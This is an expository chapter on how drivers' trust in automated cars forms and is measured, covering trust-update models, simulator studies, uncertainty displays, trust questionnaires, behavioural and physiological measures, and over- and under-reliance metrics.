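Learned trust rises when the car copes and falls when it doesn't. A simple rule puts trust, *T*, on a scale from 0 to 1:

After a success: new *T* = *T* + *g* × (1 − *T*)

After a failure: new *T* = *T* − *l* × *T*

The gain rate *g* is the share of the remaining distance to full trust that one success covers, and the loss rate *l* is the share of existing trust that one failure removes. Suppose *g* is 0.1, *l* is 0.4 and a new owner's trust starts at 0.5. The first success raises it to 0.55 and the second to 0.595. After ten successes, it is 1 − 0.5 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.83. One failure then removes 40% of that trust, which returns it to about 0.50.

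These rates are illustrative, but there is some evidence that trust approaches a limit gradually. Lee and See report that an equation of this general type, in which a fault's effect is largest immediately and then fades exponentially, explained 60 to 86% of the variation in operators' reliance on automation in a simulated plant. But a single loss rate is too simple, because a small fault with unpredictable effects reduced trust more than a large constant one. People could also come to trust a system with a systematic fault once they had learned to work around it. Drivers may therefore trust a car that always loses track of faded lane markings more than one that occasionally drifts for no obvious reason.

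The rule also assumes that the driver sees every outcome, but drivers see outcomes only while they use the system. If the owner switches the system off whenever trust falls below 0.6, they stop using it after the failure lowers their trust to 0.50. They then see no further successes, so their trust stays there. A second owner with the same car, who keeps the system on as long as trust is above 0.45, is back at 0.82 after ten more successes. Lee and See point out that people may monitor highly trusted automation less often, so trust can keep growing despite occasional faults. The rule counts a fault that the driver misses as a success.

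*Mathematical Modeling of Trust Calibration for Human–Automation Safety* (Wen and Mounir, 2025) represents trust as a probability distribution over how reliable the car might be. In the simplest version, a driver who starts with no opinion has an average trust of (*s* + 1) ÷ (*s* + *f* + 2) after *s* successes and *f* failures. One failure lowers trust from 0.92 to 0.85 after ten successes, but only from 0.998 to 0.996 after 500. Under the first rule, a failure removes 40% of trust however much good experience came before it. Wen and Mounir add a forgetting function to keep old successes from dominating indefinitely.

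### Why experience is a poor teacher of rare failures

Both rules work badly when failures are rare. If a system fails once in every 1,000 encounters with a hazard, the chance that a driver sees no failure in 500 encounters is 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or 61%. At ten encounters per working day, 500 encounters take ten weeks of commuting. Under the first rule, the trust of drivers who see no failure passes 0.99 after 38 encounters and hardly changes over the rest of that period.

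Drivers can misjudge a system's reliability without being careless, because their experience contains very little evidence of it. With a system that failed once in 10,000 encounters, 95% of drivers would see no failure in 500 encounters, compared with about 61% for a system that failed once in 1,000. A clean record is therefore only about 1.6 times as likely with the better system. A driver would need about 3,000 encounters, more than a year of commuting, to have a 95% chance of seeing even one failure of the worse system.

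Even drivers who see the car fail may learn the wrong thing from it. They can tell from one failure that the car is fallible, but not whether the cause was low sun, a wet road or a white van. If the cause was low sun, they may trust the car less in all conditions instead of only in low sun.

A manufacturer can learn much more about rare failures than a single driver can. If 100,000 cars each have 500 encounters, and about one encounter in 1,000 ends in failure, the manufacturer has about 50,000 failures to study, enough to find out which conditions are dangerous. Drivers therefore have to learn much of what they need to know about rare failures from someone else.

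### Trust over an hour, a few weeks and four months

Kraus and colleagues (2019), in *The more you know*, tracked trust during short simulator drives. In their first study, 31 people with an average age of 24 played Tetris while a Level 3 car overtook other vehicles by itself. The simulation paused after each of seven overtaking manoeuvres so they could rate their trust from 1 to 7. Halfway through, about half of them experienced a malfunction in which the car gave a signal, slowed down and stopped at the side of the road.

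The second study had 47 participants and compared drivers who had received information about malfunctions with drivers who had not.

| Group | Trust before the malfunction | Just after | After the next overtaking manoeuvre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1, malfunction | 5.69 | 5.06 | 5.74 |
| Study 1, no malfunction | 5.33 | 5.22 | 5.49 |
| Study 2, malfunction without advance information | 5.60 | 5.13 | 5.55 |
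| Study 2, malfunction with advance information | 5.75 | 5.67 | 5.83 |

Trust rose during trouble-free driving, as the rule predicts, but recovered much faster than predicted after a malfunction. On a scale converted to run from 0 to 1, drivers' trust fell by about 13% after the malfunction in the first study and recovered fully after the next overtaking manoeuvre. The failure was probably too mild to have a lasting effect, since the car announced it and stopped safely. A failure that came without warning and ended in a crash could have a very different effect.

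Takeover requests had a less consistent effect. Trust dipped after the first one and recovered. It fell again after the second and had not recovered by the end of the drive. In the group without a malfunction, trust went from 5.72 to 5.02. The car is working as designed when it requests a takeover, so a driver who loses trust may be reacting to the interruption more than to any weakness in the car.

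Kraus and colleagues cite studies in which drivers' trust in adaptive cruise control increased over the first days and weeks of use. *Understanding trust calibration in automated driving* (Qu, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) measured trust before, during and after simulator drives with takeovers. Trust rose in the short term and had dropped four months later, though it was still above where it started. Neither rule explains a drop over time unless it includes forgetting. These studies also measured how much drivers trusted the car but not whether that trust matched what the car could do, so rising trust could mean that drivers were correcting an unfair first impression or becoming complacent.

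### Displays of the car's uncertainty

A car can warn the driver that its automation is uncertain before the automation fails. *Improving the Driver–Automation Interaction* (Beller, Heesen and Vollrath, 2013) reports a simulator experiment in which one group of drivers saw a symbol, a schematic uncertain face, when the automation was uncertain, and another group got no such information. Every driver used both a more reliable and a less reliable version of the system while doing other tasks. Drivers who were shown the symbol had a longer time to collision when the automation failed. They also understood the automation's fallibility better and trusted it more.

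The longer time to collision and the better knowledge of the automation's fallibility are evidence of better calibration, because they suggest that drivers became more careful when they needed to be. The higher trust alone is not evidence of better calibration.

In 2013, Helldin and colleagues used seven bars in the instrument cluster to show how well the car could drive itself. Drivers with the bars spent longer looking away from the road than drivers without them, but took over faster when they had to. Good resolution should produce roughly this pattern, with drivers supervising less when the car can handle the driving and more when it can't.

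*Automation Transparency* (Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues, 2019) tested resolution more directly. The 34 participants did a visual search task on a tablet during a 20-minute motorway drive in a simulator. Fog reduced visibility in four steps, from about 1,000 metres to 90. In half of the conditions, the instrument cluster showed a stylised heartbeat that rose from 50 beats per minute in clear air to 140 in the thickest fog. The screen flashed red for half a second whenever the rate went up. The automation failed once, with a takeover request 7 seconds before a collision.

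Drivers with the heartbeat display matched their trust and gaze more closely to the level of uncertainty, and they took over more safely. They also reported a higher workload and did worse at the search task. Some of this drawback is unavoidable, because a display that makes people watch the road in fog leaves them less time for other tasks.

Uncertainty displays have better evidence than any other method for matching drivers' trust to the car's capability. But in this experiment, the researchers programmed the heartbeat to follow the fog exactly. A real car has to estimate its own uncertainty, and in a silent failure that estimate is wrong. The heartbeat would then stay at a calm 50 beats per minute while the car followed the wrong painted line, and a driver who had learned to rely on the display might be slower to notice the error than one who had never had it.

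### Telling drivers what to expect

In the second study by Kraus and colleagues, the informed drivers learned that reflections from large white surfaces, such as the side of a truck, could confuse the sensors. They also experienced a malfunction during practice. When a malfunction occurred in the main drive, trust fell significantly only among the uninformed drivers.

Either the information or the practice could explain this. Participants in the first study had also experienced a malfunction during practice, but without an explanation, and their trust still fell by 0.63 points in the main drive. The explanation therefore probably mattered, though comparing separate studies is risky. The groups in the second study had only 11 and 12 people, and the researchers tested each group's pattern separately, not whether the two patterns differed.

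Manufacturers may worry that describing a product's faults will put customers off, but drivers in this study who were told about the car's weaknesses did not trust it significantly less. Before the main drive, trust averaged 5.19 among the informed drivers and 5.33 among the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.63). But if the information didn't change how much drivers trusted the car, it made their trust steadier without bringing it closer to what the car could do. Kraus and colleagues measured only what drivers reported, so we also don't know whether the informed ones watched more carefully near white trucks.

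Aviation provides better evidence of a match between trust and reliability. In an experiment described by Lee and See, pilots divided their attention more appropriately between a display's predictions of aircraft movements and the raw data when they knew the predictions were not fully reliable. Those pilots could check one source against the other at any time. For the drivers on Victor's test track, explicit instructions about the car's limits were not enough. Information seems to work best when people learn from it where to look, and not just that the system is imperfect.

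### Voices and faces

Some designers give cars human voices, faces or names to make them more likeable. The meta-analysis *How Does the Anthropomorphism of Automated Vehicles Shape Human Trust?* combined 66 articles with 5,903 participants. Overall, human-like interfaces raised trust by 0.04 standard deviations compared with other interfaces, which is negligible and not statistically significant. But trust was 0.30 standard deviations higher with human-like sound and 0.48 lower with human-like visual features.

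All of these figures measure the level of trust, so they don't show that trust better matches the system's capabilities. A friendly voice cannot improve resolution if it sounds the same in sunshine and in fog. It might bring an overly suspicious driver closer to the right level of trust, but it would push an overconfident one further away. Lee and See warn more generally that trust often depends on surface features with no obvious link to what a system can do.

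A human-like feature can still be useful if it carries information. Kunze's heartbeat display and Beller's uncertain face imitate people, but they also change with the car's situation. Lee and See suggest that designers could similarly adjust trust by varying how synthetic a voice sounds, just as degrading an image makes people trust it less.

### Cars that respond to the driver's trust

A driver with the right level of trust doesn't need a warning, so a car could in principle estimate the driver's trust and intervene only when that trust is too high or too low. In Wen and Mounir's model, the car issues an alert or shows more information if estimated trust rises past a threshold after a run of successes. In simulated scenarios, the model reproduced how overtrust grows after repeated successes and how trust falls after failures. These results show that the thresholds can be calculated, but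 not that the alerts would make real drivers rely on the car more appropriately.

The comparison also requires an accurate estimate of the car's own capability. Suppose the car estimates the driver's trust at 0.95 and its own reliability in the rain at 0.70. The gap of 0.25 justifies an alert. If the car wrongly estimates its reliability at 0.95, it finds no gap and gives no alert, though the driver overtrusts it just as much. Errors in the trust estimate add to the problem, and the work of Jeevanandam and Jain suggests they can be large.

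Another risk is that a company could tune its warnings to maximise trust ratings, which is the wrong goal. Lee and See's first recommendation is "Design for appropriate trust not greater trust". In Qu and colleagues' comparison of takeover warnings, drivers trusted the system more when it asked them to monitor the road before asking them to take over than when it gave the takeover request alone. The earlier warning may well be a good idea for reasons other than the increase in trust.

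A simpler kind of adaptation has experimental support, though not from cars. In a flight simulation that Lee and See describe, participants monitored an automated engine display while tracking a target and managing fuel. When the system gave the monitoring task back to them for ten minutes, they became substantially better at detecting later automation failures. The system did this without estimating their trust. A car could similarly ask the driver to steer for a while on a quiet stretch of road, provided the handover was safe.

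### The vehicle's trust in the human

An automated vehicle can also "trust" a driver, in a figurative sense. Li, Yu and Lu (2026), in *Human-Machine Bidirectional Trust-Aware Analysis and Design for Human-Led Truck Platooning*, consider a human-driven truck leading one or more driverless trucks. The follower must set its distance from a driver who may brake or swerve. Its "trust" is a reliability score for that driver, and Li and colleagues stress that it is not a mental state.

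The score depends on how consistently the leader drives, whether they follow the rules and whether they adapt sensibly to conditions. Adaptation is the hardest to judge. Slowing down in fog should raise the score, but simple software may classify it as erratic speed.

The follower updates its score, *S*, by blending the old value with its latest rating of the leader's driving, *q*, and then sets the gap, *d*:

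New *S* = 0.8 × *S* + 0.2 × *q*

*d* = minimum gap × [1 + 0.5 × (1 − *S*)]

At 100 km/h with a perfect score, the follower keeps the minimum gap of one second, which is 27.8 metres. If the score falls to 0.3, the gap grows to 37.5 metres.

The human expects an average gap of 1.1 seconds, or about 31 metres, and their trust in the follower depends on how far the actual gap differs from what they expect. The model also assumes that people drive better when they trust the follower more. This creates a loop in which a human error widens the gap, the wider gap lowers trust, and lower trust worsens the human's driving.

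Li and colleagues simulated a half-second lapse in the leader's driving. The gap grew from about 28 metres to 37 or 38, trust fell in both directions, and everything returned to normal afterwards. Their settings make a lasting downward spiral unlikely, although they describe the loop as a possible one. Even if the human's trust fell to zero, the model would still rate their driving at 0.5 once the lapse was over. The gap would settle at about 35 metres, close enough to what an average driver expects for trust to recover.

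The study presents a framework and a simulation, with no human participants. Its model cannot represent overtrust by the human, because more trust always improves the human's driving. Li and colleagues acknowledge that some drivers may become less vigilant as they relax. The follower would then close the gap because the driver ahead was driving smoothly, even though that driver had stopped paying attention.

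Still, it makes sense for the follower to leave a larger gap when the score is low. The larger gap is safe if the low score is deserved, and only reduces fuel efficiency somewhat if it isn't.

### Whether trust is the right target

*Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Benk and Sokol, 2026) argues that researchers apply trust calibration far beyond the problems it suits. In its example, a hiker reaches a fork in the trail in fog, with a storm coming, and an AI tool correctly recommends the shorter path. The hiker follows it, finds no shelter there, slips on the wet ground and injures their head. The hiker's trust matched the tool's accuracy, but the tool had answered the wrong question. The hiker could also have waited, turned back or asked someone with more experience.

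Benk and Sokol distinguish "small-world" problems, in which the options and possible outcomes are known, from "large-world" problems, in which they are not. Trust can only be calibrated against a standard of correct performance, and a large-world problem may have no such standard, or one that shifts as the person's goals change. Calibration also reduces the decision to whether to accept the machine's answer, although working out what to decide may be harder.

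The critics accept in their own paper that calibration is useful for well-defined problems, which partly answers their criticism. Much of supervised driving is well defined. For example, a car either stays in its lane through roadworks or it doesn't, and a driver is better off knowing how often it does. The criticism applies more strongly to broader decisions about the drive, such as whether to set off in a storm. A driver with perfectly calibrated trust in the lane keeping could still make a bad decision about whether to go.

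In *How Much Trust is Enough?*, Beltrão, de Souza and colleagues (2026) argue for calibrating trust rather than simply trying to increase it. They asked 938 people about facial recognition and biometric payment systems, and they treat the answer "I trust it completely" as a sign of possible overtrust, which is a useful corrective to surveys that count it as a success. But whether complete trust is excessive depends on the system, and the respondents had only watched a short video.

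A more practical objection is that calibration may not improve results. *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report by the US National Academies, cites conflicting experiments and concludes that calibration alone is not sufficient. Calibration helps little when the person and the machine tend to fail in the same situations. Suppose a driver and a car can each deal with 90% of hazards. A driver who knows exactly when to trust the car could bring the pair to 99% if their errors are independent, but only to 90% if both miss the same hazards. The report recommends more research on directability and cooperation, so that people can influence a system as well as decide whether to rely on it.

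Kunze and colleagues note that people with appropriate trust and a sensible way of dividing their attention can still miss failures. A driver who correctly believes that the car fails once in 1,000 encounters has good reason to look away now and then. If that driver watches the road 80% of the time and failures come at random, one failure in five will occur while they are looking away. This is a problem for Level 2 cars because they require constant supervision, which is more than well-calibrated trust would lead most people to give.

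## How trust and its calibration are measured

Researchers infer a driver's trust from self-reports, behavior and physiological responses, all of which also vary for reasons unrelated to trust. To judge whether that trust is calibrated, they also have to measure how well the car performs in the same conditions.

Kohn and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, found 30 measures in use. The most common was a questionnaire that researchers had written themselves, often with a single question, which makes results hard to compare between studies. Walker and colleagues (2023), in *Trust in automated vehicles*, judged trust measures by three standards from psychological testing and concluded that the measures often fall short on all three. A measure is objective if different researchers would score it the same way, reliable if its results are consistent, and valid if it measures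 what it is supposed to.

### The Jian scale

Jian, Bisantz and Drury published the best-known questionnaire, the Trust in Automated Systems Scale, in 2000. People rate twelve statements from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Five express distrust, such as "I am wary of the system" and "The system is deceptive". The other seven express trust, such as "The system is dependable" and "I am confident in the system".

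To get a single score, researchers subtract each distrust answer from 8 and then average all twelve answers. A driver who answers 2 to every distrust statement and 5 to every trust statement scores (5 × 6 + 7 × 5) ÷ 12, or about 5.4. Without the subtraction, the same driver would score about 3.8.

The HRI Scale Database's expert audit, *Trust in Automation* (2025), credits the scale with 6 of 13 good practices in questionnaire design. The 2000 paper did not define trust and reported no test of reliability or validity. The scale's developers had tested single words, but it is unclear whether they tested the finished statements.

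McGrath and colleagues (2025) supplied much of the missing evidence 25 years later in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, which reports two studies of 270 people each. Participants read about a self-driving car or another AI system, which performed well or badly in the first study and behaved with more or less integrity in the second. In both studies, trust scores were about 1.6 standard deviations higher among people who read about the better car, a very large difference. The scores also predicted whether people intended to use the system, even after allowing for their general tendency to trust machines. However, no participant sat in a car, and McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that people don't always do what they intend to do.

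In both studies, the answers fell into two related groups, roughly the distrust statements and the trust statements. This may be because people respond differently to negative wording, or because trust and distrust are partly separate attitudes. If they are separate, averaging all the answers into one score loses information. For example, the driver of a Level 2 car may sensibly be confident that it will usually stay in its lane but wary of it near roadworks, and that wariness lowers their score.

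Some of the statements also don't fit cars well. It is hard to say what "underhanded" lane keeping would be, and a driver could be very "familiar with the system" because they have seen it fail so often. The questionnaire may also bias answers more generally. Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues tested for this in *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'?*, and Kohn's group cite the study as evidence that the questionnaire makes trust look too high. Such a bias matters a lot when researchers want to know whether drivers trust a car too much, but little when they use the same questionnaire to compare two displays.

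### Körber's questionnaire

Moritz Körber's Trust in Automation questionnaire has 19 statements and is based on a definition of trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to the actions of an automated system. The statements cover the system's reliability, how well the user understands it, familiarity with similar systems, the developers' intentions, the user's general tendency to trust automation, and trust itself. Researchers can score each topic separately, which is usually better than averaging all 19 answers, because a statement such as "I already know similar systems" measures a driver's past experience and reveals little about how far they trust this car.

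The HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation (TiA)* (2025) reports that this questionnaire followed 8 of the 13 practices, including tests of reliability and validity. The auditors were not satisfied that the final statements capture Körber's definition, and they note that he added two statements after the analysis.

One questionnaire statement is "The system might make sporadic errors". Agreeing with it lowers a driver's trust score, even though it is true of every car on sale. A driver who has read the manual carefully may score lower than one who thinks the car is perfect. That is reasonable for a measure of how much people trust a system, but it means that a higher score is not necessarily better.

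### Shorter scales and altered ones

Questionnaires with 12 or 19 statements take too long to answer during a drive, so researchers usually present them at the end. By then, drivers may have forgotten how they felt earlier in the drive. McGrath and colleagues therefore selected the three best-performing Jian statements, which are about being confident in the system, finding it reliable and being able to trust it. In two further studies with about 180 people each, the short version distinguished good systems from bad ones and predicted intentions about as well as the full scale. Those studies used descriptions of a virtual assistant, so they provide no direct evidence about drivers.

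Asking a single question is faster still. Kraus and colleagues did this after each overtaking manoeuvre to track trust. In another method, people press a button whenever their trust rises or falls. Frequent answers let researchers average trust over the whole drive. If one driver gives ratings of 5 throughout and another gives 5, 2, 2 and 5, their averages are 5 and 3.5, but a questionnaire at the end would show the same trust for both. Walker and colleagues nevertheless recommend single questions only when there is no alternative, because researchers cannot check one answer against others on the same topic.

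*Development and validation of the situational trust scale for automated driving (STS-AD)* presents a driving-specific questionnaire that measures trust in a particular situation rather than trust in the system generally. In one of the validation studies, people drove two simulator routes, one with lane keeping alone and the other with both lane keeping and adaptive cruise control. The results supported treating situational trust as a distinct kind of trust. This is useful for studying calibration because a car's capability also varies with the situation.

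Researchers often change established questionnaires to suit their own system. *Systematic Review of the Use and Modification* (2025), which examines uses of the Jian scale, warns that altering parts of a validated survey can easily undermine it. If a researcher dropped the five distrust statements because they sound odd for a car, the driver who scored 5.4 would score 5.0 with the same opinion of the system, and a comparison with an earlier study would falsely show a drop in trust.

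Even small changes are hard to avoid. In the short version that McGrath's group tested, "the system" became "the AI assistant". This probably did little harm, but Walker and colleagues advise keeping the original wording and answer scale wherever possible. Researchers who make changes should report the exact wording and check that the altered version still works.

### What drivers do

Researchers can also watch how drivers behave, which avoids interrupting them. Each behaviour has a usual interpretation and several other possible causes.

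| Behaviour | Usual interpretation | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Looking at the road often | Low trust | Heavy traffic, boredom, being told to watch |
| Taking over from the car | Low trust | An exit coming up, confidence in one's own driving |
| Reading or playing a game | High trust | An urgent message, an experimenter's instructions |
| Leaving the automation on | High trust | A heavy workload, tiredness, habit |
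| Reacting slowly to a failure | High trust | Fatigue, a phone in the hand, a confusing scene |

Drivers' glances are among the best-supported measures of trust. Walker and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Hergeth's group in which drivers who reported more trust monitored the automation less often. But drivers who trust a Level 2 system may still watch the road closely because its rules require it. Kohn and colleagues cite evidence that people also check automation more when they have too little else to do.

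People with a high workload may leave a task to automation even if they distrust it, because they have no attention to spare. People also tend to rely more on themselves when the stakes are high, so a driver who takes over on a mountain road but leaves the system on along a straight one may trust it equally on both.

Doing other activities while the car drives itself is a particularly weak sign of trust when the experimenter has asked drivers to do them, as in many takeover studies. To learn about trust, researchers would have to let drivers choose whether to pick up a tablet, then record how long they use it.

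Agreement with the car is also an ambiguous sign of trust, because a driver who approves its proposal to overtake may have wanted to overtake anyway. Some researchers therefore have people decide for themselves first, and count only the cases where the automation disagrees and the person switches to its choice. This works when automation advises someone on a desk task, but it is difficult to do while driving at 100 km/h.

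Kohn and colleagues recommend pairing behavioural measures with a questionnaire, so that researchers can separate trust from other explanations for the behaviour. They also warn against averages that discard the timing of interventions. A driver who leaves the car in control four times out of five has a reliance rate of 0.8, whether the one intervention came in clear weather or just before a crash.

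### Heart rate, sweat and brain activity

Researchers can estimate trust from heart rate and skin conductance, on the assumption that a driver who trusts the car should be less stressed. Stress raises the heart rate and makes the skin sweat, which changes how well it conducts electricity. But exciting music or a near miss caused by another driver can produce the same response as distrust. Kohn and colleagues advise against using heart rate or skin conductance as the main measure of trust, and they regard brain recordings as mostly exploratory.

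A small simulator study shows that these signals can disagree. In *Physiological Assessment of Driver Trust in Automated Vehicles Under Distinct Driving Styles*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) had 13 drivers supervise a car on the same route three times. The car drove normally first, then aggressively and hesitantly in random order. The aggressive car touched kerbs and took corners too fast, while the hesitant one braked early, crept along and stopped for a long time. Drivers completed the Jian scale after each drive.

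| | Normal | Aggressive | Hesitant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported trust, compared with normal | – | Lower (*p* < 0.01) | No detectable difference (*p* = 0.77) |
| Gaze fixations longer than 0.4 s | 115 | 134 | 201 |
| Average length of a fixation | 0.60 s | 0.66 s | 0.55 s |
| EEG power at the front of the head, compared with normal | – | Lower | Lower |

The number of long fixations changed most in the hesitant car, where reported trust hardly changed. The researchers suggest that drivers stared because they trusted the car's decisions less. Another explanation is that the hesitant drive took longer, which left more time for fixations of every length. The average fixation was shorter than in normal driving, so a count per minute would be more informative than a total.

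The brain recordings are inconclusive, because EEG power at the front of the head fell in both unusual drives, while reported trust fell clearly in only one. Li, Hu and colleagues treat their results as preliminary. All participants also drove the normal route first, so practice and tiredness could have affected every comparison with it.

### Why a trust score cannot show calibration

A driver who scores 5.4 on the Jian trust scale could be trusting the car too much if it fails at every tenth set of roadworks, or too little if it fails at every ten-thousandth. However good the questionnaire is, researchers cannot tell which from the score alone.

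In a 2015 road study that Walker and colleagues describe, 15 people new to adaptive cruise control used it on ten drives over two months. Their scores on the Jian trust scale rose steeply after the first drive and levelled off after the fifth, but their trust did not necessarily settle at a level that matched the system's capabilities.

Walker's group recommend that researchers studying calibration explain how they relate trust to the automation's performance and to reliance, what experience drivers have had, and how they define a situation. Defining a situation is difficult because two wet bends may look identical to a driver even though reflections interfere with the car's camera on only one of them.

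Walker and colleagues also argue that assessing the balance between trust and capability qualitatively offers more insight than measuring it objectively. A qualitative assessment can help explain why a driver switched the system off. But without a measure of capability, two research teams could watch the same driver, disagree about whether the trust was excessive, and have no way to resolve the disagreement.

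The survey by Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller found that the way researchers measure calibration often limits what they can conclude about methods for improving it. For example, many studies count how often people follow an AI system's advice. Benk and Sokol point out that researchers use this count to measure both calibrated trust and appropriate reliance. A design could therefore appear to improve trust calibration when it had only changed behaviour. Conversely, users may report high trust in a system that agrees with them without relying on it appropriately, according to *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026).

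### Choosing a measure of capability

Whether a driver's trust is well calibrated also depends on how the car's reliability is measured. Suppose an automatic braking system meets 100 hazards and brakes for 90 of them, but also brakes 60 times for no reason. Its recall, the share of hazards it brakes for, is 90%. Its precision, the share of its braking that was justified, is 60% (90 of 150 events). A driver who puts their trust at 75% trusts the system 15 points too little judged by recall and 15 points too much judged by precision. Recall matters more to a driver deciding whether to watch for pedestrians, and precision to one deciding whether to worry that the car will brake needlessly in front of a lorry.

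*Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) examined how closely people's trust in a medical AI system matched its performance. The 418 participants each saw the system assess 15 skin lesions and rated every prediction from 0 to 100 for trust, trustworthiness and likely accuracy. The researchers then compared the ratings with six measures of the system's performance. Average trust was about 70, close to the share of correct predictions participants had seen but significantly different from the other five measures. The researchers warn that this match could be a coincidence.

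Their results also show how the distance between trust ratings and performance measures can mislead. Participants saw one of five sets of lesions, and the system performed better on some sets than on others. Which set a person saw explained about 6% of the variation in trust ratings but 31% of the variation in distance. It seems more likely that people gave similar ratings whichever set they saw than that they noticed the differences in quality. If they had adjusted their trust to the quality of the predictions, the set would have explained much of the variation in ratings and little of the variation in distance. Ventura and colleagues, however, take the figures as a sign that people did notice the differences.

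The three ratings were almost interchangeable, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.93. This makes it hard to study trust as a separate attitude, but it may help in measuring calibration, because an estimate of accuracy is already in the same units as the system's performance.

### The gap between trust and trustworthiness

CRiDiT, a test system for chatbots, makes the comparison while a person is using the AI. Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026), in *CRiDiT*, estimate the person's trust, *H*, and the system's trustworthiness, *M*, both from 0 to 1. The signed gap is

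Δ = *H* − *M*

A threshold, τ, allows for small differences. The person overtrusts the system if Δ is greater than τ, undertrusts it if Δ is less than −τ, and is well calibrated in between. If *H* is 0.80, *M* is 0.70 and τ is 0.07, Δ is +0.10 and CRiDiT classifies this as overtrust.

The sign of the gap is useful because overtrust and undertrust need different remedies. But when researchers average gaps, positive and negative ones can cancel out, as with the three drivers in the lane-keeping example, who estimated how many bends the car could take without help.

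| | Dry motorway | Heavy rain | Roadworks | Average gap | Average size of gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | −16 | −7 | +23 | 0 | 15 |
| Ben | 0 | +7 | +35 | +14 | 14 |
| Carla | −10 | −10 | −10 | −10 | 10 |

The figures are in percentage points. Ana's average gap is zero because her positive and negative gaps cancel, but it is the largest when the signs are ignored. With a threshold of 8 points, she is well calibrated on average but undertrusts the car in one condition and overtrusts it in another.

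These drivers gave their estimates as percentages, so subtracting the car's success rate makes sense. CRiDiT puts two different kinds of measure on one scale. Its trust estimate starts from questionnaire answers between 1 and 7, which Ding and colleagues convert by subtracting 1 and dividing by 6, so an average answer of 5 becomes 0.67. Its trustworthiness estimate starts at 0.925, the chatbot's score on a general knowledge test. But someone who answers 5 out of 7 is not predicting that the chatbot will be right 67% of the time.

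Ding and colleagues tested the system with 15 people working on legal, financial or hiring tasks. All 15 sessions were classified as undertrust at the start, before participants had interacted with the chatbot, even though they had reported a fairly positive attitude towards trusting it. On the legal tasks, where the threshold was 0.06, a participant would have needed an average answer of about 6.2 to avoid that label.

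One legal session also shows a problem of timing. A researcher was secretly adding flaws to some of the chatbot's answers.

| Step | What had just happened | *H* | *M* | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Opening questionnaire | 0.658 | 0.925 | −0.267 |
| 4 | Participant's trust rose after an earlier flaw | 0.876 | 0.730 | +0.146 |
| 5 | Researcher added a second flaw | 0.876 | 0.492 | +0.384 |
| 6 | Participant rated the flawed answer | 0.650 | 0.492 | +0.158 |

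The largest gap, at step 5, arose because CRiDiT lowered its trustworthiness estimate before the participant had seen the answer. The participant reacted sensibly after seeing it. In a car, a similar system could flag a driver as overtrusting as soon as a camera failed, before the driver could notice anything on the road.

The thresholds didn't work as intended either. Ding and colleagues set the lowest one for legal tasks to make the system most sensitive there, but the gap crossed it at only 64% of steps, compared with 69% for hiring and 82% for finance, because the legal gaps happened to be smaller. A threshold of 0.06 means little unless the two estimates being compared mean the same thing in every setting, and the researchers acknowledge that nobody has validated the common scale.

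The gap between trust and trustworthiness also doesn't show which of the two is wrong. Correcting the chatbot's answers narrowed the gap in all six cases of overtrust because it raised the trustworthiness estimate. In three of those cases, the participant's trust rose too. A gap that narrows because the system improved is not evidence that the person has become better at judging it.

For cars, researchers could avoid much of this by asking drivers to predict, for example, how many of the next 100 wet bends the car will take without help, then comparing the prediction with a count from the same bends. People may be bad at percentages, but both numbers refer to the same thing. If researchers have only ordinary trust ratings, they can check whether the ratings rise and fall with the car's performance, as Kunze and colleagues did with fog. This tests whether trust moves in the right direction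 without requiring a common scale, but it cannot show whether the overall level of trust is right.

### Two drivers who rely on the car equally often

Even a gap of zero can hide dangerous behaviour. Suppose that a car meets 100 difficult situations and would fail in ten of them. Erik and Fay each leave it in control 90 times and intervene ten times. Erik intervenes in all ten failures. Fay intervenes in ten situations that the car would have handled. (The example is invented.)

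| | Erik | Fay |
|---|---|---|
| Relied on the car, and it coped | 90 | 80 |
| Relied on the car, and it failed | 0 | 10 |
| Intervened when it would have failed | 10 | 0 |
| Intervened when it would have coped | 0 | 10 |

Both drivers rely on the car 90% of the time, and the car can handle 90% of the situations. A comparison of these totals would make both of them look perfectly calibrated. Two other rates separate them:

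Over-reliance = failures in which the driver relied on the car ÷ all failures

Under-reliance = unnecessary interventions ÷ all situations the car could handle

Erik's over-reliance is 0 ÷ 10 and his under-reliance is 0 ÷ 90, so both are 0%. Fay's over-reliance is 10 ÷ 10, or 100%, and her under-reliance is 10 ÷ 90, or about 11%. She relies on the car both too much and too little across the same 100 situations, and a single trust score could not show both. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) uses the same pair of rates for lawyers who use AI, but counts correct decisions instead of errors: how often they accept correct output and how often they catch incorrect output.

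An over-reliance percentage depends on its denominator. Fay's ten missed failures are 100% of the failures that occurred, but only 11% of the 90 times she relied on the car. Both figures are correct, but 11% sounds like a minor weakness and doesn't show that she missed every failure. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* reports little agreement on which metrics to use, so a percentage labelled "over-reliance" is hard to interpret without its formula.

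Ten failures is also a small sample. A driver who intervened in ten situations at random would miss all the failures about a third of the time, so Fay may have been guessing rather than systematically wrong. If a car fails once in 1,000 situations, researchers would need about 10,000 situations per driver to see ten failures, so they usually make the simulated car fail more often. This gives drivers good reason to be more careful than on the road.

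Under-reliance is also difficult to measure because once a driver intervenes, researchers can't observe what the car would have done. In a simulator, they can replay the situation without the driver's input. On a public road, they have to estimate the outcome from the car's planned path, and that estimate may be wrong in cases where the driver saw something the car missed.

Researchers also can't tell from the two rates why Fay missed the failures, or whether Erik was watching during the 90 situations the car handled, as a Level 2 system requires. Fay may have trusted the car too much, looked away, or seen the hazard and reacted too late. To answer both questions, researchers would also need to record drivers' glances and test their awareness.

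### Which measure answers which question

| Question | Suitable measure | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| How much do drivers say they trust the car? | Full Jian or Körber questionnaire, unaltered | Whether the car deserves it |
| How does reported trust change during a drive? | Three-statement scale or a single question, repeated | What caused the change |
| Do drivers trust the car in this situation? | Situational trust scale | Whether they act accordingly |
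| Do drivers keep monitoring? | Glances at the road and the displays | Whether they understand what they see |
| Do drivers leave the driving to the car? | Interventions, time with the automation on, freely chosen other tasks | Whether trust, workload or habit is the reason |
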